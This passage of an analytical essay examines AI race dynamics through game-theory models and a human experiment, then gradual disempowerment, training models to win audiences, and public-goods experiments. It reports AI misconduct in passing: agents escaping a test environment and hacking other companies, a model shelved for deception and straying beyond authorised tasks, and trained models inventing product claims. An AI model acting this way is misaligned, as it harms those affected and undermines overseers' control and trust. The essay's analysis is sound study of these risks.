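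In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading AI gets ahead of it. Suppose a firm's profit grows by α a year when it races and shrinks by β a year when its rival races, so both firms' profits grow by α − β when both race. Safety research moves at a fraction g of racing speed. If the risk of disaster is a constant λ a year, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research when

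λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

With α at 15%, β at 10% and g at one half, the two firms do better by slowing down only if the risk of disaster is above 2.5% a year. At 2% a year, the chance of a disaster within 20 years is about one in three, but both firms would still rather race. Racing leaves them both better off by their own standards, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They count only their own lost profits, and everybody else bears the rest of the harm.

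When the risk is low, racing is the model's only equilibrium of the kind studied. As the risk rises, restraint becomes an equilibrium too, and eventually it is the only one. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium.

The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can, and that divide their resources between speed and safety. They found that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and increases the risk of disaster. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

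### Which game is it?

People who disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma often disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much each racer adds to the risk. Suppose two states can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 0. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. If only one state races, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise that state wins. If both race, they cut more corners, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 15%, and each is equally likely to win.

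A state that races alone gets 0.9 − 0.1C on average. A state that pauses while the other races gets −0.9 − 0.1C. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each gets −0.15C.

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | 0 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −1.8 | Assurance game |
| 30 | 0 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −4.5 | Pausing is dominant |

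If C is below 9, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If C is between 9 and 18, each state does best by matching the other. If C is above 18, each state does better by pausing, even if the other races.

**A prisoner's dilemma.** The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that the temptation to race won't go away. Overfishing eventually destroys its own profits, which gives fishers a reason to hold back. AI, by contrast, doesn't become scarcer with use, and a developer that gets ahead may be able to stay ahead for good, so its rivals would have no later chance to punish it. They may not even be able to see what it is doing.

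In the post's model, a player does best by racing while no one else does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma from the start. According to the post, this assumption could be wrong, because racing makes it harder to keep the AI under control. But the dilemma still holds if the decision-makers believe that racing alone is best.

**An assurance game.** *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) defeats itself. Supporters of a race say that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage. But an AI that powerful could make China's nuclear weapons useless, so China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. If America couldn't stop spies from stealing the work, China could keep up, but stopping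 them would make an attack more tempting.

A decisive advantage would also require a sudden leap in ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap would leave the system's makers little time to learn how to control it, and losing control of a system able to defeat every army would be a disaster for them. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for courts and elections to restrain.

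Katzke and Futerman conclude that well-informed states would prefer that everyone hold back, and would race only if they expected others to. This conclusion depends on their assumption that states mainly want to survive. In the example above, a state that only wants to survive gains nothing by winning, compared with a joint pause, so its payoff for racing alone is −0.1C, which is below 0 however small C is. A state that wants to dominate the world, or a company that wants the profits, still values winning.

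Even in an assurance game, states may need a lot of trust to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example of such a game, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. But they also describe a case in which America sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. America considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

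Dasdan argues that a catastrophe would hurt the winner too, but this may not deter anyone from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when everyone suffers the same catastrophe, the harm doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting. The paper calls the result a "suicide region", where players race even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose, in the example, that a second racer adds nothing to the 10% risk. If the rival races, the state gets −0.9 − 0.1C from pausing and −0.1C from racing. Racing is better by 0.9 however large C is, but only because the state's choice doesn't affect the risk. If a second racer instead raises the risk from 10% to 15%, pausing is better when C is large enough. C also matters if the rival pauses, because the state's choice then determines whether the risk is 10% or zero.

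Dasdan's point therefore isn't enough to show that racing is irrational. The rational choice for each player depends on how much its own decision changes the chance of a catastrophe. The fifth-best developer's decision probably changes it little if four others will keep racing anyway.

Roussel and colleagues also consider the size of the lead. They compare racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, with pausing to make AI safe, after which a state may still win if it is far enough ahead. Both states race when they are nearly level and fear a catastrophe less than losing, and both pause when they fear a catastrophe enough. In between, there is an assurance game and a case in which the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Smaller rewards for winning make pausing more attractive, as does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

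The players may also disagree about the risk. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe from racing alone at 1% instead of 10% would race unless a catastrophe were at least 99 times as bad as winning is good. If one government believes the chance is 10% and the other believes it is 1%, the first may be in an assurance game, willing to hold back if the other does, while the second would race whatever the first did. A promise from the first government to hold back wouldn't change the second's choice, but evidence about the risk might.

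Some developers don't want everyone to stop. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the whole field to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states will build it first. By his standards, a slower race would be better than the current one, but a complete halt might be worse.

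### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a simplified race. The researchers recruited people online, paired them and asked each person to run a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved them forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players who chose Unsafe also earned more points in the round. Against a Safe rival they earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for choosing Safe, and against an Unsafe rival they earned 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

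A player who won or tied could also suffer a setback and lose everything. For players who always chose Unsafe, the probability of this, p, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the risk.

If players make the same choice in all nine rounds, these are their average payoffs:

- If both choose Safe, each gets 50 + 9 × 1 = 59.
- If both choose Unsafe, each gets (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p).
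- A lone Unsafe player gets (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − p) = 121.6(1 − p).
- A lone Safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose Safe when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which means p is at least 0.515. It is an equilibrium for both to choose Unsafe when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which means p is at most 0.921. Both players do better if they both choose Safe than if they both choose Unsafe when p is above about 0.13.

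| p | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Lone Unsafe player | Lone Safe player | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 95% | 59 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | Safety is dominant |

With these fixed choices, the race is a true prisoner's dilemma only when p is between about 0.13 and 0.515. None of the three groups was in that range.

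In the assurance game with p at 60%, a player should choose Safe only if there is more than a 68% chance that the other will. In the one with p at 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Yet participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people choose Safe more often, but the data didn't support this. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

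These numbers may understate how sensibly participants behaved, because participants could change their choice every round. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. Over nine rounds, this carries a 10% risk of a setback even when p is 90%, and yields an average payoff of about 99 instead of 59. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, always choosing Safe was never an equilibrium.

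The title's claim about falling behind comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, and the evidence for it is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis, but in another version this result could have been due to chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

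There is better evidence that people respond to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the researchers allowed for this, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

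The setback in this experiment affects only a player who wins or ties, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the losers. A player who feared a setback could avoid it by letting the other win, but developers who fear that a rival will lose control of its AI can't protect themselves by letting that rival win.

### Does fear make the race faster?

People describe a loop like Richardson's arms race, in which each side reacts to the other's weapons. When one developer speeds up, its rivals fear falling behind and speed up too, which gives the first developer a reason to go faster again. Anthropic tries to stay at the front so that it can set an example on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company because he thinks its speed leads others to race towards superintelligence as well.

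Fear between states could raise the risk of war as well as speed up research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The experiment allows a rough estimate of the loop gain. Suppose a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time. If a rival's Unsafe move makes the odds 1.9 times as high, the probability rises from 50% to about 66%, or by 16 percentage points. If the rival responds just as strongly, the loop gain is about 0.16 × 0.16, or between 0.02 and 0.03, so the loop would quickly die out. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may react much more strongly than people playing for £2, but this experiment doesn't show how strongly.

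Bessent's remark is better evidence that fear affects policy, since he gave fear as the reason for not pausing. But the remark explains why America keeps its current speed, while a loop requires America to speed up each time China does. Developers also have other reasons to speed up, such as customers, investors and better chips. Smith's objection to Richardson's model, that military budgets can grow for reasons inside each country, applies here too.

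A second loop could speed up AI development even without rivalry, because better AI helps researchers build the next version faster. Axios reported in July that Claude, Anthropic's own model, was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and in September that OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". In a race, this loop could also make it harder for any company to slow down, because a small lead might grow into a large one and each month of delay would put a company further behind.

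There are also balancing loops. The faster AI advances, the more often it may go wrong in ways that frighten its makers. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused its model training. Roussel and colleagues argue that rising public and expert concern since 2023 is also making a joint pause more attractive to governments.

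This brake works only if smaller accidents come before a catastrophe and give developers a reason to slow down. Even then, a developer may conclude from those accidents that it needs better security rather than a slower pace.

### When developers held back alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development on its own if necessary. The first version of its safety policy committed it to do so if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) published a new version without the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

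The new policy gave a different reason. It said that if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Even a company that didn't care about money might accept this, though it is also convenient for a company that does. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

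Yet in the month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic began holding back Mythos, a powerful model that could find and exploit serious security flaws in widely used software. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later statement that the company held the model back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

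Amodei's estimate is vague, and he has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. But it fits the Armstrong model, in which a leader can give up part of its lead for safety. Anthropic also stayed in the race despite the delay, and was still releasing new frontier models in November. The delay may have slowed the company's research less than its sales, since a developer can keep a model from customers while working on the next one.

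OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach but still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after it disclosed the breach. Later that month, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), along with the Wall Street Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

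OpenAI appears never to have released that version, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) covers the release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI therefore went without a new top model for perhaps a month longer than it had planned. It is unclear whether the delay hurt the company overall. A model that deceives its users could have driven away customers or caused an expensive accident, so shelving it may have been in OpenAI's own interest whatever its rivals did. If so, the decision is weak evidence that a company can hold back when doing so is against its interest.

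Anthropic's latest delay is a better test because it affects training. On 30 November, the company said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The training delay could last longer if progress is unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

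Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had delayed training by more than a month, so they already knew part of the news. Rivals have little reason to match a pause they can't verify, and Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company can check the original start date or see when training begins.

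The longest of these delays lasted about four months, and none came when a developer believed that a rival was about to win permanently. They show that developers can slow down, but a company that can wait six weeks may be unable to wait two years. The delays were also too short to test the warning in Anthropic's policy that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped.

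Anthropic appears willing to accept a longer delay if its rivals must accept it too. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Competition may not explain the whole difference, because he calls the shorter wait an experiment.

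## Whether AI weakens markets, media and governments together

When one institution fails people, they often turn to another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for better benefits, and journalists can expose a government that ignores its voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken markets, culture and governments at the same time, so that none of them could make up for the others. Unlike scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize power, the paper's scenario doesn't require any AI to seek power, and people may never notice a moment when they lost it.

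The idea has since reached a wide audience. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains it with an imaginary hammer company, where robots make the hammers and AI agents run the business side.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and his co-authors make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these institutions need human work and thought.
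3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Weakness in one institution spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people will no longer control resources or events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A company has to offer pay and conditions that workers will accept. A government needs the taxes those workers pay, and soldiers and police who will follow its orders. Ideas have also needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would soon die out.

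Competition makes this trap hard to escape, because a firm or army that keeps people in jobs AI does better will lose ground to rivals that don't. The same kind of selection can drive out careful firms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will lose first to teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, their work could spread even when it doesn't reflect what people value.

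It's less clear how much institutions serve people because they need their labour. Governments in rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who mostly don't work but do vote. Kulveit could reply that pensioners have always lived in societies that depended on workers, so we don't know how they would fare in one that didn't.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

The nearest real example is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource instead of from taxes on its people's work. Kulveit and his co-authors use these states as evidence that governments respond less to citizens they don't need. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

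*Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which use oil money to support their citizens while giving them little political power. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So resource income may do more to keep people out of politics than to make them poor, and it may do less harm where they already have political power.

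Rulers of oil states still have to worry about revolts. Saudi Arabia promised to spend much more on housing and benefits in 2011, when protests were bringing down other Arab governments. If AI could do the work of police and soldiers, rulers would have less to fear from revolts, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger.

A tax on AI would also make governments more dependent on income from AI. One way to avoid this is to give people assets instead of yearly payments. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, Tom Davidson suggests that a government could use AI taxes to give everyone money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new government decision each year, though they would still rely on the state to protect their property.

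### How weakness could spread

One possible loop runs between markets and governments. As wages fall, AI's owners receive more of the national income and can spend more on lobbying. Governments that rely on taxes from AI companies may then regulate them lightly, which lets the companies automate more.

Another feedback loop involves media and culture. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, they may come to see handing decisions to AI as normal, and then hand over more. A government that needs its citizens less also has less reason to protect independent media, and voters without independent media find it harder to notice what their government is doing.

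| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Governments that need citizens less respond to them less | Mixed evidence from oil states |
| Rivalry makes governments reluctant to slow AI down | Officials' own statements, such as Bessent's about China |
| Competition for audiences makes AI less truthful | Simulations with two small AI models |
| Less truthful media stop voters correcting governments | Conjecture when AI is the cause |
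| AI-made culture leads people to hand over more decisions | Conjecture |
| AI wealth buys looser rules, which allow more automation | Lobbying is familiar, but the full loop is conjecture |

Links that look weak one at a time can be strong together. Suppose AI directly removes 10 points of human influence, on a scale of 100, from each of three institutions. Each point lost in one institution then costs each of the others r points. The total loss in each institution is

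10/(1 − 2r).

With only two institutions, it would be 10/(1 − r).

| r | Loss in each of two linked institutions | Loss in each of three |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | Continues until no influence is left |

When r is negative, the institutions compensate for one another. For example, a government might respond to falling wages by redistributing income. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is over whether r is positive or negative, and nobody has measured r.

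Kulveit complains in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that people keep moving the problem from one institution to the next. When he says workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When he says the state will have less reason to redistribute it, they answer that democracy or culture will prevent that. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but thinks people overlook that all the institutions weaken for the same reason, which is that they need people less. In the example with r at 0.4, people would lose about 21 points of influence over the economy if AI directly weakened only the economy, compared with 50 if it directly weakened all three.

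The value of r could also change. A government that still depends on voters may compensate for a weak job market, but one that no longer does may make things worse, and that shift would create a tipping point.

### Training AI to win over an audience

Some experimental evidence on the media link comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title refers to Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. They used real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles, with 1,024 of each for training and another 1,024 for testing. Another AI model simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages, gave their thoughts and picked one.

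El and Zou tried two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, they trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred and discarded the rest. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what audience members would think of each message. They had another AI model check the resulting messages for misleading claims and other harms.

Their headline results pair a gain in each setting with a rise in harmful content:

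| Setting | Gain | Rise in harm | Harmful share before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation | 5.70% to 6.97% |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% |

In each pair of percentages, the gain is in points above an even split, so the "6.3%" in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained one. The rise in harm is relative to a low starting level. Deceptive marketing rose by about three pitches per thousand, and social media disinformation by about 31 posts per thousand.

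Only the social media figures for gain and harm come from the same trained model. The sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised deception by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in deception comes from Llama after text feedback. In elections, the gain comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The election result looks slightly worse when both figures come from Llama, which gained 4.9 points with 26.2% more disinformation.

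Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But deception and success didn't always rise together. With text feedback, Llama gained 2.4 points on social media while its disinformation fell by 28.9%. Qwen produced 57.1% more deceptive pitches after rejection fine-tuning but gained almost nothing in sales.

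People also found the trained models more persuasive. In El and Zou's test, people compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). We don't know whether misleading claims were the reason.

The experiment doesn't show that all sellers end up worse off. Trained versions of Llama won about 56% of sales comparisons against the untrained version, but when versions trained by the two methods competed, they split the audience almost evenly. So a seller has a reason to train its AI, but much of the advantage may disappear once its rivals do the same. If training is expensive, all the sellers lose a little. They could still gain overall if better advertising led people to buy more, but the experiment couldn't test this because audience members had to choose one of the two messages.

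El and Zou's study also doesn't show that the effect grows over time. They trained each model once, and the simulated audience never learned to distrust it. Real customers who felt cheated might stop buying, which would limit the effect, or sellers might respond to their distrust with even stronger claims. Courts could also step in, since El and Zou note that making up what a product is made of could break US consumer law.

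### AI trained for a world that doesn't react

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that most AI training has a similar limitation. Developers train AI on past data and test it on benchmarks that don't respond to it. Once the AI is in use, people and institutions adapt to it. Pilots who rely on autopilot lose some of their flying skills, regulators rewrite rules for automated trading, and rival companies retrain their own AI. The patterns the AI learned then stop holding, and the more aggressively it exploits them, the more reason others have to change quickly. Trivedi and colleagues call this *self-undermining*.

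They imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when AI assistants have made so many false restaurant bookings that tables stand empty while people can't get dinner. This could happen to a restaurant with 30 tables where, at first, 30 parties book and all turn up. Then AI assistants start booking three restaurants for each party and choosing one at random at the last minute. The restaurant notices that two thirds of its bookings don't turn up, so it accepts 90 bookings.

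An average of 30 parties still arrive, but the number now varies. On nearly half of evenings the restaurant turns people away, and on nearly half it has empty tables. On average, it turns away about 1.8 parties an evening and leaves the same number of tables unused. Diners and restaurants are both worse off, but a party that went back to making one booking would have no backup if the restaurant turned it away.

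This example has a shared loss and a lock, but the decline soon levels off. Even with a hundred bookings per party, the restaurant would waste only about 2.2 tables an evening. It could also charge a deposit, which would make extra bookings expensive.

Self-undermining is partly a balancing loop, because a trick stops working once others adapt to it. The danger is that everyone adapts in ways that leave them in a worse equilibrium. But a bad equilibrium isn't necessarily lose-lose. Trivedi and his co-authors mention pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating, which hurts customers but benefits sellers.

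Trivedi and his co-authors also point out that developers can update an AI in days, while new laws and skills take months or years. Institutions may have adapted to earlier technologies because they had more time. The co-authors support their argument with examples and a formal model, but they don't measure how often AI undermines itself or how much harm it does.

### Formal power and real power

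Critics reply that people will still own the companies, elect the governments and run the courts. Davidson points out that even if nobody earns wages, the income from AI will go to its owners, who can use that income to decide what AI produces, including which films and articles. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Davidson also expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that would warn them if they were about to lose control, and thinks every citizen could have an AI that represented their political interests.

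Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. Kulveit also doubts that the few dozen people at the top of states and companies really control them, and says leaders often serve their institutions instead. If a government's AI followed the interests of the state, officials might do no more than approve its decisions. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

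Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those who resisted. The example supports Kulveit's point that a title can survive without power, but it doesn't show that power can be lost without a fight.

People could lose power less noticeably if AI controlled which options they saw. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND calls this "agenda control". A minister might choose freely among three policies without knowing that an AI had excluded a fourth. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. These trends would be useful evidence, though people might also override AI less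 often because its advice had improved.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. But people organise against technologies that threaten them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a worldwide and permanent loss of influence less likely.

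This is a gap in the argument, but resistance may not be a reliable brake. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to stop AI. The striking writers had leverage because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, strikes will lose force as AI replaces more workers, so resistance would work best early on. They also expect security forces using AI to be able to contain a revolt. Jedlička thinks they treat this possibility too briefly, and he expects serious conflict if large groups lose out.

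Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason for optimism, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and can use AI to help solve it. Kulveit replies that by then, weaker AI will already have changed the institutions that decide what later AI is for. How much this matters depends on whether people could reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain influence. Depending on AI isn't enough, because people can often replace a service they depend on.

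### Would the owners lose too?

The lock is the easiest of the three features of a lose-lose trap to find here. A firm that refuses to use AI may lose customers to one that does, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Davidson thinks the people in charge could escape this because there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly and AI could help them reach agreements. But the six coastal parties that share the mackerel are also few, and they have failed for years to agree on how to divide it.

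The evidence for a reinforcing loop is much weaker. Some of the links are plausible, but nobody has shown that a loss of influence in one institution eventually causes a larger loss in the same institution.

The hardest feature to establish is that everyone loses. If AI takes over most jobs and its owners keep control of it, they gain wealth and power while everyone else loses influence. That would be terrible for most people, but it wouldn't be lose-lose. Davidson thinks this is more likely than everyone losing. He guesses that, if developers can make AI do what they intend, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes these as rough notes, so the figure is little more than his opinion.

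One person who replied to Davidson added that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI. Even where the law allows it, people without savings can't buy many shares. Wider ownership would make the outcome fairer, but it wouldn't help if the owners lost control.

Davidson describes how AI could weaken markets, media and governments together. In his scenario, about 20 companies and several groups of countries compete using AI that makes money but partly follows aims of its own. People adopt beliefs that justify giving it more freedom, and companies stop offering AI that tells people unwelcome truths. Countries can't agree to stop because none will let another inspect its systems. He considers the scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

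Suppose AI that its owner fully controls earns 5% a year. A faster AI earns 8%, but uses a quarter of that for aims nobody chose, which leaves the owner with 6%. If the part that escapes the owners' control also grows at 8% a year, these are the results after 50 years:

| | All owners keep full control | All owners use the faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' wealth compared with the start | 11.5 times | 18.4 times |
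| Share of all this wealth that owners control | 100% | 39% |

An owner who kept full control while the others switched would end up with only 62% as much wealth as each of them. This puts the owners under pressure to switch. They would get richer, but the share of the total they control would shrink to 15% after 100 years.

Whether the owners have lost depends on what they care about. Those who want comfortable lives are better off than when they started, and better off than they could have been by acting together. Those who want to influence the future would have done better by agreeing to keep full control. Kulveit and his co-authors similarly distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Owners would lose by any standard under absolute disempowerment, but that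 would require institutions to stop serving even the people who own them.

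## What has stopped such declines

People sometimes stop a shared decline. Laboratory experiments give the clearest evidence of how, because researchers can change one rule at a time and see what people do with real money.

### Why people stop contributing

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) put 140 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, every student got 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project, and each token in the project paid each of the four members 0.4 tokens. Students would earn 32 tokens each if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But each student lost 0.6 tokens on every token they contributed.

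The researchers also asked each student how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About 55% would give more if the others gave more, 23% would give nothing whatever the others did, and the rest followed other patterns. Over ten rounds, with new partners each time, contributions fell. Simulations based on the students' answers suggested that this happened because most students wanted to give a little less than the others did, and not simply because they had become more pessimistic about one another. That preference was enough to push groups towards giving nothing, even though most members weren't selfish.

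Suppose everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the last round. If contributions start at 12 tokens, they fall to 9.6, then 7.7, and reach 1.6 by the tenth round. If everyone also gave 2 tokens no matter what, contributions would settle at 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. A little unconditional giving therefore sustains much larger contributions in a group of people who copy one another.

### Punishment and discussion

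In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used the same payoffs but let people pay to punish one another after seeing what each had given. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's earnings for the round. In groups that stayed together, people gave about 38% of their tokens without punishment and 85% with it. In groups whose members changed every round, the figures were about 19% and 58%.

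If three members give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of 32. Three punishment points cut that to 30.8, so free riding no longer pays. The points cost the punishers only 3 tokens in total, but a selfish person would leave even that expense to somebody else, so the method depends on some people being angry enough to pay.

People also sometimes punish the wrong person. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the experiment in 16 cities. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, people often punished those who had contributed more than they themselves had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, and cooperation in those cities hardly improved.

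Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, compared fines with discussion. Eight people each had 25 tokens to invest. A token invested privately returned 5 units. If the group put X tokens into a common pool, the pool returned 23X − 0.25X² units in total, shared in proportion to each person's contribution. The group did best with 36 tokens in the pool, which earned 324 units more than investing them privately. But if each person contributed whatever was best for them given the others' choices, the pool would hold 64 tokens and this gain would fall to 128 units, or 40% of the maximum.

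| Rules | Share of the maximum surplus | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no fines | 21% | 21% |
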